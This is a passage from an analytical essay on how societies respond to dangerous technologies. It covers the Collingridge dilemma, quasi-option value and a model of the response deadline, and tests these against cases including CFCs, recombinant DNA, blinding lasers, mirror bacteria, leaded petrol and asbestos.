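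Parson's evidence is the most useful here because it shows where the dilemma has been weak in practice. But in many of the successes he describes, regulators started late and caught up. He warns that this counts as success only "if nature is sufficiently forgiving", meaning that no sudden collapse or irreversible change happens first.

### The value of waiting

Economists used mathematics to reach advice similar to Collingridge's. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting has a value of its own when a choice is irreversible and people expect to learn more. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, gave the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

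Suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam. If it builds now, the dam is worth £100 million. The untouched valley is worth either £160 million or £20 million, with equal probability, depending on whether its plants are medically useful. A survey will settle the question in ten years. The valley's average value is £90 million, so a simple comparison favours the dam.

The government could instead wait for the survey. If the valley proves to be worth £160 million, the government keeps it. If not, it builds the dam, which is worth only £80 million because it starts ten years late. On average, waiting yields (160 + 80) / 2 = £120 million, £20 million more than building at once. The OECD calls this gain the quasi-option value.

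Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general proof. Let D be the value of building later, V the value of keeping the valley, and E the average over everything that might turn out to be true. For a government that has not yet built, the value of being able to choose later with better information is

E[max(D, V)] − max(E[D], E[V])

The first term is the average result of choosing after the survey, and the second is the best average result of choosing before it. A government that has seen the survey can still make the choice it would have made without the survey, so the first term is never smaller than the second. In the example the difference is 120 − 90 = £30 million. The OECD's figure is £10 million lower because it compares waiting with building at once, and building at once is worth £10 million more than never building.

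The proof requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn, but it doesn't require the government to dislike risk. If the survey would reveal nothing, waiting would yield £90 million at best, so the government should build now. If the government could cheaply remove the dam and restore the valley, building now would leave both choices open.

The original result covers all-or-nothing choices, but many choices are matters of degree, such as how much pollution to allow. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the argument for holding back applies to more of these than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later, or the reverse.

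Estimates of how much waiting is worth differ widely. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to price the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of giving up another year of learning was more than three-quarters of what they would pay for the improvement.

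The theorem does not settle whether a government should delay a dangerous technology or delay regulating it. The OECD notes that waiting to act on climate change avoids irrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Regulation can also be hard to undo. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that detailed rules for a new technology "risk freezing early assumptions into law".

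But a legislature can repeal a bad law more easily than a society can recover from a catastrophe, so the argument favours early restraint where the danger is grave enough. For smaller dangers it may favour waiting to regulate, since deaths for lack of a useful medicine are also irreversible. The calculation also needs probabilities, which Collingridge thought people seldom have when a technology is new.

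### The four parts of the response lag

The response lag has four parts. Detection is the time researchers need to confirm that the harm is real or likely. Agreement on the cause is the time it then takes for the people with power to act to accept what is producing the harm. Decision is the time they take to adopt a binding measure, and effect is the time before that measure reduces the danger.

Parson's cases show why agreement can take so long. Scientists have honest doubts about any newly proposed cause of harm, and companies with money at stake add more, some of which they present as science. A decision may then have to wait for a legislature to create new legal powers. Even after the decision, the effect can be slow. For example, a law on exhaust fumes that applies only to new cars leaves the old ones on the road until their owners scrap them.

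Suppose detection takes two years, agreement ten, the decision five and its implementation eight, for a total of 25 years. Halving the time for detection would save one year, while halving the time for agreement would save five. Better monitoring therefore helps little if most of the delay comes from disputes or old equipment.

The parts can also overlap. A government may act before scientists agree, and Parson recommends this when waiting for better knowledge could allow serious harm. He adds that rules made this early must be easy to tighten or loosen as knowledge improves. He acknowledges a political drawback, which is that elected bodies would have to hand more authority to technical experts.

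### A simple model of the deadline

The faster a danger grows, the shorter the lag a society can tolerate. Exposure here means the amount of a dangerous technology in use, such as the tonnes of a chemical that factories sell each year. If exposure doubles every d years and the response lag is L years, exposure grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) before the response works. Over a five-year lag, exposure grows by about 40 per cent if it doubles every ten years, and by a factor of 1,024 if it doubles every six months.

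Now suppose that the harm becomes irreversible when exposure reaches K times its level at the first warning. The response is in time only if 2^(L/d) is less than K, or equivalently if

L < d × log2(K)

Here log2(K) is the number of doublings needed to multiply exposure by K. For K = 100 it is about 6.6.

| Doubling time | Longest lag if K = 100 | Longest lag if K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 66 years | 100 years |
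| 2 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 5 years |

A response that takes 20 years would be in time in the first row but far too late in the last. Even a much higher threshold adds little time when growth is fast. If exposure doubles every six months, raising the threshold tenfold adds only about 20 months. The danger can also look distant until very late, because exposure is still at half the threshold six months before reaching it.

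The model assumes steady doubling, a single threshold, a lag that does not depend on growth, and a response that stops all further growth at once. But real growth slows down. A product that started with a thousand users and doubled them every six months would have a billion after ten years, and would soon run out of potential users. If growth slows before exposure reaches the threshold, the true deadline is later than the one the formula gives, or there is no deadline at all.

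Growth can also change the lag. Parson finds that as a harmful activity expands, its opponents win the argument for control more easily. But expansion also creates more companies, workers and customers with a reason to resist control, a process Collingridge called entrenchment and Hughes called momentum. The formula includes neither effect, and either could outweigh a moderate difference in doubling time.

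Some harms have no threshold. Each thalidomide injury was irreversible, so no response after the first injury could have been in time for everyone. Lateness is then better measured by the number of people the delay harmed. If exposure doubles at a steady rate, about half of all exposure so far falls within the latest doubling period, so responding one period sooner prevents roughly half the harm.

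The formula can also set the deadline too late. A persistent pollutant keeps accumulating as long as people release any of it, so halting the growth in emissions may not be enough. An organism that escapes from a laboratory could do irreversible damage even if only one laboratory works with it. Each year of delay is another chance for such an accident to happen, so no period before the deadline is safe.

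People rarely know where the threshold is before they cross it, so the model is more useful for explaining why a response at ordinary speed can be too slow than for predicting when time will run out.

### Five questions about any response

Historians can rarely measure K, but they can often find the dates and quantities that show whether a society acted before permanent harm and why. Five questions bring them out:

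1. When did the first credible warning appear? A warning is credible if informed people could have checked the evidence for it at the time, even if most of them dismissed it.
2. When did the first binding action follow? Laws, court orders and enforceable treaties count, while voluntary promises do not. The full response lag is usually longer than this interval, because a binding measure takes time to work.
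3. How much did exposure grow in between?
4. What could nobody undo afterwards? The answer should separate harm to particular victims from harm that continued to spread or took away the means of correcting it.
5. What decided the timing? A cheap substitute, a visible accident, a small number of producers or a well-organised opposition might each explain it, and so might luck.

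## Cases where the response came before the worst harm

People acted ahead of the worst harm from CFCs, blinding laser weapons and, so far, mirror bacteria. They also acted early on recombinant DNA, although the danger may always have been small. How early they acted varied widely. CFCs had already damaged the ozone layer when governments agreed to limit them worldwide, whereas nobody has yet made a mirror bacterium.

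### CFCs and the ozone layer

Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as refrigerants in the 1930s because earlier refrigerants could catch fire or poison people. The American chemical company DuPont sold them as Freon. According to Visionlearning, a science education site, Freon had 15 per cent of the refrigerant market by 1938, and annual sales of aerosol cans using CFCs had reached 2.3 billion by 1968.

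The first warning appeared in *Nature* in June 1974. Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, argued that CFCs are so stable that almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. They drift for decades until they reach the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. There the ultraviolet splits them and frees chlorine atoms, which react with ozone (O3) in two steps:

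Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can go on to destroy thousands more ozone molecules.

Other chemists could check this reasoning at once. In *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, Rowland (1995) recalls sending a draft to the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who invited him to lecture on it in Stockholm in April 1974, before publication. The World Meteorological Organization issued its first global statement on the risk in 1975 (WMO, 2025).

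Governments also acted quickly to ban CFCs in aerosols. Oregon passed a ban in 1975, and the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. Sweden did the same at about that time, and Canada and Norway followed. These bans cost little because manufacturers could switch to other gases or pump sprays, and many American shoppers had already given up CFC sprays.

The response then stalled for most of a decade. World production of the two main CFCs fell by about a quarter between 1974 and 1982. But demand for refrigeration, air conditioning, foam and electronics kept growing, and by 1987 production was almost back at its 1974 peak. Because CFCs last so long, the amount in the atmosphere roughly doubled between the warning and the treaty.

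Scientific uncertainty contributed to the delay. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. By 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 per cent. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes by then, since no government seemed likely to require them.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but not to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this ozone hole. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but the software that processed its data had flagged them as probable errors.

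Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, thirteen years after the first warning. They did not yet know what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and research aircraft were flying into it from Chile that month to find out. Two weeks after the treaty, NASA announced the decisive evidence that chlorine was responsible. Acting before there was agreement on the cause shortened the response lag.

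#### A treaty that needed strengthening

The 1987 Montreal Protocol was too weak to stop chlorine from building up in the stratosphere. It required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. But the treaty also provided for regular scientific reviews, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. In 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries to the start of 1996, with a later one for developing countries.

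In a 1996 paper in *Nature*, Harry Slaper and colleagues estimated the effect of those revisions. In their model of the United States and north-western Europe, skin cancer rates quadrupled by 2100 without restrictions on CFCs and doubled under the original treaty. Under the 1992 terms, the increase peaked at almost 10 per cent around 2060. Because the treaty was easy to revise, as Collingridge had recommended technologies should be, it did more good than its original terms would have.

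A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies fought the first controls, and DuPont advertised its doubts about the science. In September 1986 the main American industry group endorsed international limits, partly because it feared that the United States would otherwise act alone and leave foreign competitors unrestricted. In early March 1988 DuPont still refused a request from three senators to stop production. Later that month, after a large scientific review found ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop.

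CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could expect to sell the replacements. People still argue about whether the science or the prospect of profit mattered more to its managers. But for many uses, good substitutes were not yet on sale when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. Companies had little reason to pay for developing them until the treaty guaranteed demand, so the treaty helped to produce the substitutes that made compliance affordable.

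#### The world without the treaty

In 2009, Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, and colleagues modelled what would have happened if CFC production had grown by 3 per cent a year. By 2065, the world would have had 67 per cent less ozone than in 1980. Skin-burning ultraviolet radiation would have more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer. The result depends on nobody acting later, when the damage was obvious. People probably would have acted, but CFCs stay in the air for decades, so a ban in 2020 would have left most of that century's damage in place.

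The governments that signed in 1987 were slow to act, but the danger was also growing slowly. Production that grows by 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double, so it grows by about half during a thirteen-year delay. If production doubled every two years, it would grow about ninetyfold over the same period.

It was also lucky that industry had chosen CFCs rather than bromine compounds. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than the chlorine in CFCs. He thought bromine compounds would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists understood the cause.

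#### Damage and recovery

Damage had already begun when the treaty was adopted, and it continued afterwards. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked only around 2000, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, so the full response lag was about 26 years. Their levels have since fallen by about a third relative to those before the ozone hole. Every country has ratified the treaty. The official 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies remained in place. Scientists finished its successor, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026, and the full text is due at the end of the year.

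The ozone hole varies from year to year with the weather. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone at its deepest, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles on 18 September (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole with NASA, attributes the greater loss to weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track.

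The ozone layer could recover later than projected in 2022. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are slowing the recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), the emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

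Even on the earlier schedule, the Antarctic ozone hole will have lasted for more than eighty years. Since most people don't live that long, the loss over Antarctica was irreversible on the scale of a human lifetime, as were the additional skin cancers. Governments prevented a far worse and wider loss, but they acted too late to avoid some irreversible harm.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed a method for making recombinant DNA that was simple enough for many laboratories to use.

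In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have joined bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows researchers complied.

About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with safeguards matched to its estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and researchers would continue to put off the most dangerous experiments. A lawyer warned the scientists that they might be liable for any injuries, which by several accounts helped focus their attention.

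The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules in June 1976, just under two years after the letter. The rules bound only scientists it funded, but companies followed them voluntarily. Some local politicians wanted more say, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments there. It set up a review board of ordinary residents and then allowed the work under a city law.

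Exposure barely grew during the moratorium, because few laboratories could do these experiments and those that could had stopped. It grew enormously afterward. Drug companies were selling human insulin made by engineered bacteria by the early 1980s, and genetic engineering is now routine in laboratories worldwide.

#### Did the rules prevent a disaster?

The kinds of experiment Berg's letter described have not caused an epidemic, but that alone doesn't show whether the precautions worked or the danger was always small.

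The loosening of the rules provides better evidence. In 1979 researchers working with NIH found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its rules substantially between 1979 and the early 1980s. Many more scientists then did the same kinds of work with weaker safeguards, and the feared outbreaks still did not occur. If strict containment had been preventing serious harm, some sign of that harm should have appeared once the rules were relaxed. Most of the experiments were probably quite safe, although the lack of outbreaks does not show that every experiment the technique later made possible was safe.

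James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the alarm was a mistake. Berg continued to defend it, because nobody had the relevant evidence in 1974 and the pause lasted only months. The reasoning behind quasi-option value implies that a short delay can be worthwhile even when the danger turns out to be imaginary. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg also doubted that scientists could easily repeat Asilomar on a newer subject. In 1975 most scientists worked at public institutions and could speak freely, while many of their successors work for companies or have their own commercial interests.

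#### The questions that Asilomar left out

The organisers of the Asilomar conference limited it to laboratory safety and deliberately set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in 2015 that Asilomar let experts decide which risks were worth discussing, leaving the public to react to an agenda it had no part in setting.

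A defender can reply that 150 people were able to agree in four days because the agenda was narrow. If they had also had to settle the future of human heredity, they might have produced no rules at all.

But one of the excluded dangers, biological weapons, was real. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was secretly setting up a large programme to apply the new genetics to such weapons. The programme continued into the early 1990s, even though a treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the conference. The safety rules could not have stopped it. The experts had responded early to the risk of an accident, which they could partly control, and left deliberate misuse to diplomats, who failed to prevent it.

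### Blinding laser weapons

By the 1980s, portable lasers could permanently damage soldiers' eyes from a distance. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and campaigned for a ban.

The laser weapons were close to deployment by 1995. Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, was offering a laser that could injure eyes at two or three kilometres, and Human Rights Watch documented several American programmes. The United States had resisted a ban but changed its policy that September and cancelled a rifle-mounted laser in October. On 13 October 1995 governments adopted a protocol banning them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. The protocol came into force in July 1998, twelve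 years after the Swedish and Swiss warning, and more than a hundred states have joined.

The protocol bans the use or transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether as their only combat function or as one of several. It defines blindness narrowly, as a severe loss of sight with no prospect of recovery. Countries may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, disable enemy sensors and dazzle people temporarily, even if doing so accidentally blinds a soldier.

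That narrowness helps explain why armed forces accepted the ban. They already relied on lasers for aiming and had reason to fear that a public scandal over blinding would discredit those lasers too. A blinding weapon offered them little that a rifle did not, and any country that introduced one could expect others to use the same weapon against its own soldiers and pilots. Campaigners also made governments imagine thousands of young veterans coming home blind, with no treatment available.

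No army has since blinded soldiers on a large scale with laser weapons. The treaty deserves some of the credit, because it came before any army had trained with them in large numbers or built its plans around them. But the protocol does not ban development or production, and it has no inspectors. A government that badly wanted a blinding laser could have built one, so low demand may have mattered as much as the law.

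States gave up an option they could do without, as the United States did when it cancelled its nuclear-powered bomber and cruise missile in the 1960s. But they gave this one up together, and before they had learned from a war how much harm it would do.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that none exists and that none could evolve from existing life. If scientists made one, immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it. It could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species that nobody could remove.

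Scientists had talked about this possibility for decades, but nobody had assessed it thoroughly. In December 2024, 38 scientists in nine countries published a warning in *Science* together with a long technical report. They urged that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that several of the leading scientists who now oppose making mirror bacteria once pursued that goal.

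Their change of mind was easier because they had little to give up. According to the Carnegie Endowment, mirror bacteria appear to have no substantial benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave countries a strategic advantage. The main suggested use for mirror bacteria is to make mirror-image molecules for medicines, and the WHO thinks advances in ordinary chemistry could meet that need.

#### What institutions have done so far

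AMR.Solutions' *The threat of mirror bacteria* (2025) reports that the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, set up to build an international agreement against research aimed at creating mirror life, supported conferences in several parts of the world during 2025. At a meeting that marked fifty years since Asilomar, participants signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have ruled out paying for work aimed at creating it. The British public funder UKRI has gone less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

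Diplomatic activity increased in 2026. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter in which biosecurity groups report on their own work, describes a joint statement by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. The two groups called for national and international frameworks and reaffirmed that nobody should ever create such organisms. The British government also committed to work on identifying and reducing the risks, including through international discussions.

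The first binding measure came from the United States on 20 July 2026, nineteen months after the warning. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. The ban appears in a footnote, and the policy as a whole covers dangerous research with bacteria, viruses and other biological agents. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

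Like the NIH rules of 1976, the policy works through research grants. A company using private money could still legally try to make a mirror bacterium, and the US government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such work. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that no government had banned this work by law as of September 2026 and that scientists disagree about whether to impose a ban at this stage.

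Some of the disagreement is about how much other research to restrict. Medical researchers want to keep working with individual mirror-image molecules, and WHO does not regard these molecules as a focus of concern. But some advances in this work could also bring a complete mirror organism closer. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, writes that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect, even though nearly everyone agrees that creating it would be a terrible idea.

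The broader American policy has critics too. ASM, the main American society of microbiologists, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that prohibiting research could hinder the detection and treatment of disease, and that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Because the mirror-life ban is part of that policy, its future may depend on how a dispute about other research is resolved.

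#### How much time remains

WHO estimates that the ability to make mirror life is at least a decade away and would take large investments. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. Either estimate would leave time for ordinary diplomacy, since the CFC treaty took thirteen years and the laser ban nine.

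The estimates may prove too long. The UK government's July 2026 progress report on its *UK Biological Security Strategy* warns that AI, automated laboratories and cheaper DNA synthesis are developing faster than policy and could, in the longer term, lead to significant advances in mirror biology.

Partial compliance is also more dangerous with mirror bacteria than with CFCs. When factories in eastern China illegally released CFC-11 in the 2010s, monitoring stations detected it, the emissions fell again, and the ozone layer's recovery was delayed only slightly. But a single laboratory that made and released a viable mirror bacterium could undo everyone else's restraint. An agreement that covers most countries and funders might therefore fail completely, even though a similar agreement on CFCs would have done much to protect the ozone layer.

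### How far the cases support premise 4

Premise 4 holds that redirection takes effect before irreversible harm. The intervals in the table run from the first public warning to binding action.

| Case | First public warning | Binding action | Interval | Irreversible harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | June 1974 | Global treaty, September 1987 (aerosol bans from 1975) | 13 years | Yes, over Antarctica |
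| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 | NIH funding rules, June 1976 | 2 years | None known |
| Blinding lasers | 1986 | Treaty, October 1995 | 9 years | No large-scale use |
| Mirror bacteria | December 2024 | US federal funding ban, July 2026 | 19 months | None |

The case of CFCs is the strongest evidence that societies can prevent a disaster, because the danger was certainly real and the industry was worldwide. On a strict reading, though, it contradicts premise 4, because the Antarctic ozone loss will outlast most of the people who were alive when it began. It supports the weaker claim that societies can redirect a dangerous technology before the worst of the harm when the danger grows slowly.

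Blinding lasers satisfy premise 4 as written. They give moderate support, because they would have permanently blinded people, but armies had little to gain from blinding them. Recombinant DNA gives only weak support. The scientists reacted impressively fast, which is evidence for premise 2, but they probably had no disaster to prevent.

Mirror bacteria cannot yet count as evidence for premise 4. The warning came unusually early and institutions have taken it seriously, but no one can say the response was in time until it covers privately funded work and other countries, and has held for as long as someone is able to make the organism.

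## Cases where the response came after irreversible harm

Leaded petrol, asbestos and thalidomide permanently harmed large numbers of people before governments or companies took them off the market, so premise 4 failed in all three cases. People warned about lead and asbestos decades before effective action, while thalidomide did its damage in about four years. Social media may be another case, but researchers still disagree about how much it harms children and whether the harm lasts.

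### The *Late lessons* reports

*Late lessons from early warnings*, a well-known 2001 report by the European Environment Agency, an EU body, collects such cases. It covers fourteen hazards that were by then understood well enough scientifically to judge how governments had handled them. Each case study was meant to establish when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what authorities and others did or failed to do, the resulting costs and benefits, and the lessons for later decision-makers. The agency wanted the conclusions to reflect what people knew and believed at the time, without relying on hindsight.

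Most of the contributors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who helped discover the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on CFCs and related chemicals. The contributors knew the evidence well but had a stake in how the story was told, and the editors pointed this out.

The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added cases including leaded petrol, mercury, tobacco smoke and the pesticide DDT. Nearly all the cases in both volumes concern dangers that proved real, so they are better evidence of how delay happens than of how often it happens.

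The first volume ended with twelve lessons. Several are ways for governments to look harder for trouble, such as monitoring health over decades, checking how people use a product in practice, and listening to workers and others without scientific training. The rest are mostly about how governments should make decisions, and include comparing a product with its alternatives, keeping regulators independent of the companies they regulate, and acting once there are reasonable grounds for concern.

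In its 2013 conclusions, the European Environment Agency argues that governments should act on weaker evidence when the harm could be irreversible. The economists who developed quasi-option value made a similar argument. The agency attributes much of the delay to politicians and investors who look only a few years ahead, scientists who habitually demand strong proof, and companies that want to recover what they spent on a plant before they change it.

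The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) separates failures to detect a danger from failures to act on a known one. Thalidomide was mainly a failure to detect the danger, and lead and asbestos were mainly failures to act.

| Case | First credible warning | Main response | Longest part of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | West German limit, 1972; US limit, 1973 | Agreement |
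| Asbestos | 1898 | UK dust rules, 1931; UK ban, 1999 | Decision |
| Thalidomide | 1959 (nerve damage); 1961 (birth defects) | Withdrawal from sale in West Germany, November 1961 | Detection |
| Social media and children | 2017 | Australian age limit, in force December 2025 | Agreement |

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors had a powerful new engine that "knocked" because the petrol in it ignited too soon. The company's chemist Thomas Midgley, who later helped develop CFCs, found that adding tetraethyl lead to the petrol stopped the knocking. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to make the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and advertising.

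Physicians had known since Roman times that lead was a poison. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger at street level on busy roads. The Surgeon General, its head, asked the companies whether they had considered public health. Midgley replied that they had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within days of each other, and another 35 had severe symptoms. New York banned leaded petrol. General Motors had paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the lead additive on animals. The contract let Ethyl, the company that sold the additive, comment on and approve the reports before publication. The bureau announced that the public was in no danger.

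The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that nearly everyone would be using it before "the public and the government awakens to the situation". Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on lead, asked how anyone could control the fuel's use across a whole country the way an inspector might in a factory. Ethyl's president called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and left doctors to prove it was dangerous.

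The meeting lasted less than seven hours, and the participants never discussed alternatives, though at least one existed. In 1921 Midgley had used petrol blended with 30 per cent alcohol to drive to an engineers' conference, and had praised how cleanly it burned. But alcohol was expensive, and Needleman and Gee think it would also have been much less profitable for the companies.

#### Forty years of company research

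After the conference, a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that wider or longer exposure might be harmful. It urged the government to keep investigating, but the Public Health Service never did, and for the next forty years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive.

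The toxicologist Robert Kehoe led most of the research. He compared workers who handled the lead additive with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that some lead in the body was normal and harmless. Critics objected that both groups had breathed the same fumes. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City and found lead in them too, which seemed to settle the dispute.

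Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth, explained Kehoe's result in 1965. Stray lead had kept contaminating Patterson's rock samples, so he began looking for its source. He and his colleagues studied Greenland ice, deep-sea fish and ancient mummies, and found that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe had found lead in the farmers because industry had spread it almost everywhere, so the farmers could not show what an uncontaminated body looked like. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

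#### How the phase-out began

Medical evidence and the catalytic converter both helped end leaded petrol. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit new cars with converters to meet the limits in the Clean Air Act, and lead ruins the platinum in a converter. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners, on health grounds, to reduce the lead in petrol, and in 1976 a court upheld the order against a challenge from Ethyl and DuPont.

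West Germany had already limited lead in petrol in 1972. Britain, which had Europe's largest factory for lead additives, moved more slowly until a well-funded public campaign in the early 1980s. Around the same time, Germans began to fear that car exhaust was killing their forests and wanted catalytic converters, which need unleaded petrol. In his account of European policy for Needleman and Gee's history, Nigel Haigh calls the coincidence "pure chance".

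American refiners halved their use of lead between 1976 and 1980, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. The United States banned leaded petrol for cars in 1996. According to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries still used it in 2002. Algeria, the last of them, stopped in July 2021, 99 years after Clark's warning. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* calls for action on it.

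#### The lasting damage

Between 1976 and 1980, 99.8 per cent of young American children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. The estimated pre-industrial level is 0.016 micrograms per decilitre. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) calculates that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, an average of 2.6 points each. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost an average of 5.9 points.

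The total includes lead from paint and pipes, although petrol was the main source from the 1940s to the 1980s. McFarland and colleagues had to use petrol consumption to estimate exposure for children born before national blood surveys began.

ACAMH's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* reports that in 2024 the same three researchers attributed 151 million cases of psychiatric disorder over 75 years to childhood lead exposure. That figure is less secure because, as SciTechDaily points out, it depends on the published links between lead and mental illness being causal.

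Reaching agreement was by far the longest part of the lag. In 1922, informed people already had good reason to suspect that leaded petrol was dangerous, but the companies that sold it controlled the research and could keep the question open for half a century. During that time, lead emissions from American cars rose from almost nothing to about 200,000 tonnes a year. Premise 2 held, since eminent scientists gave an early public warning, but the warning changed very little for decades.

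### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat, and manufacturers put it in insulation, textiles, brake linings and building materials. Its fibres can cause lung scarring, called asbestosis, and lung cancer. They can also cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year.

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* traces the many warnings that followed. In 1899 a London doctor saw a man of 33 who said he was the last survivor of ten people in his workroom. The doctor described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but nobody checked the man's story. That year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles. By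 1918 North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

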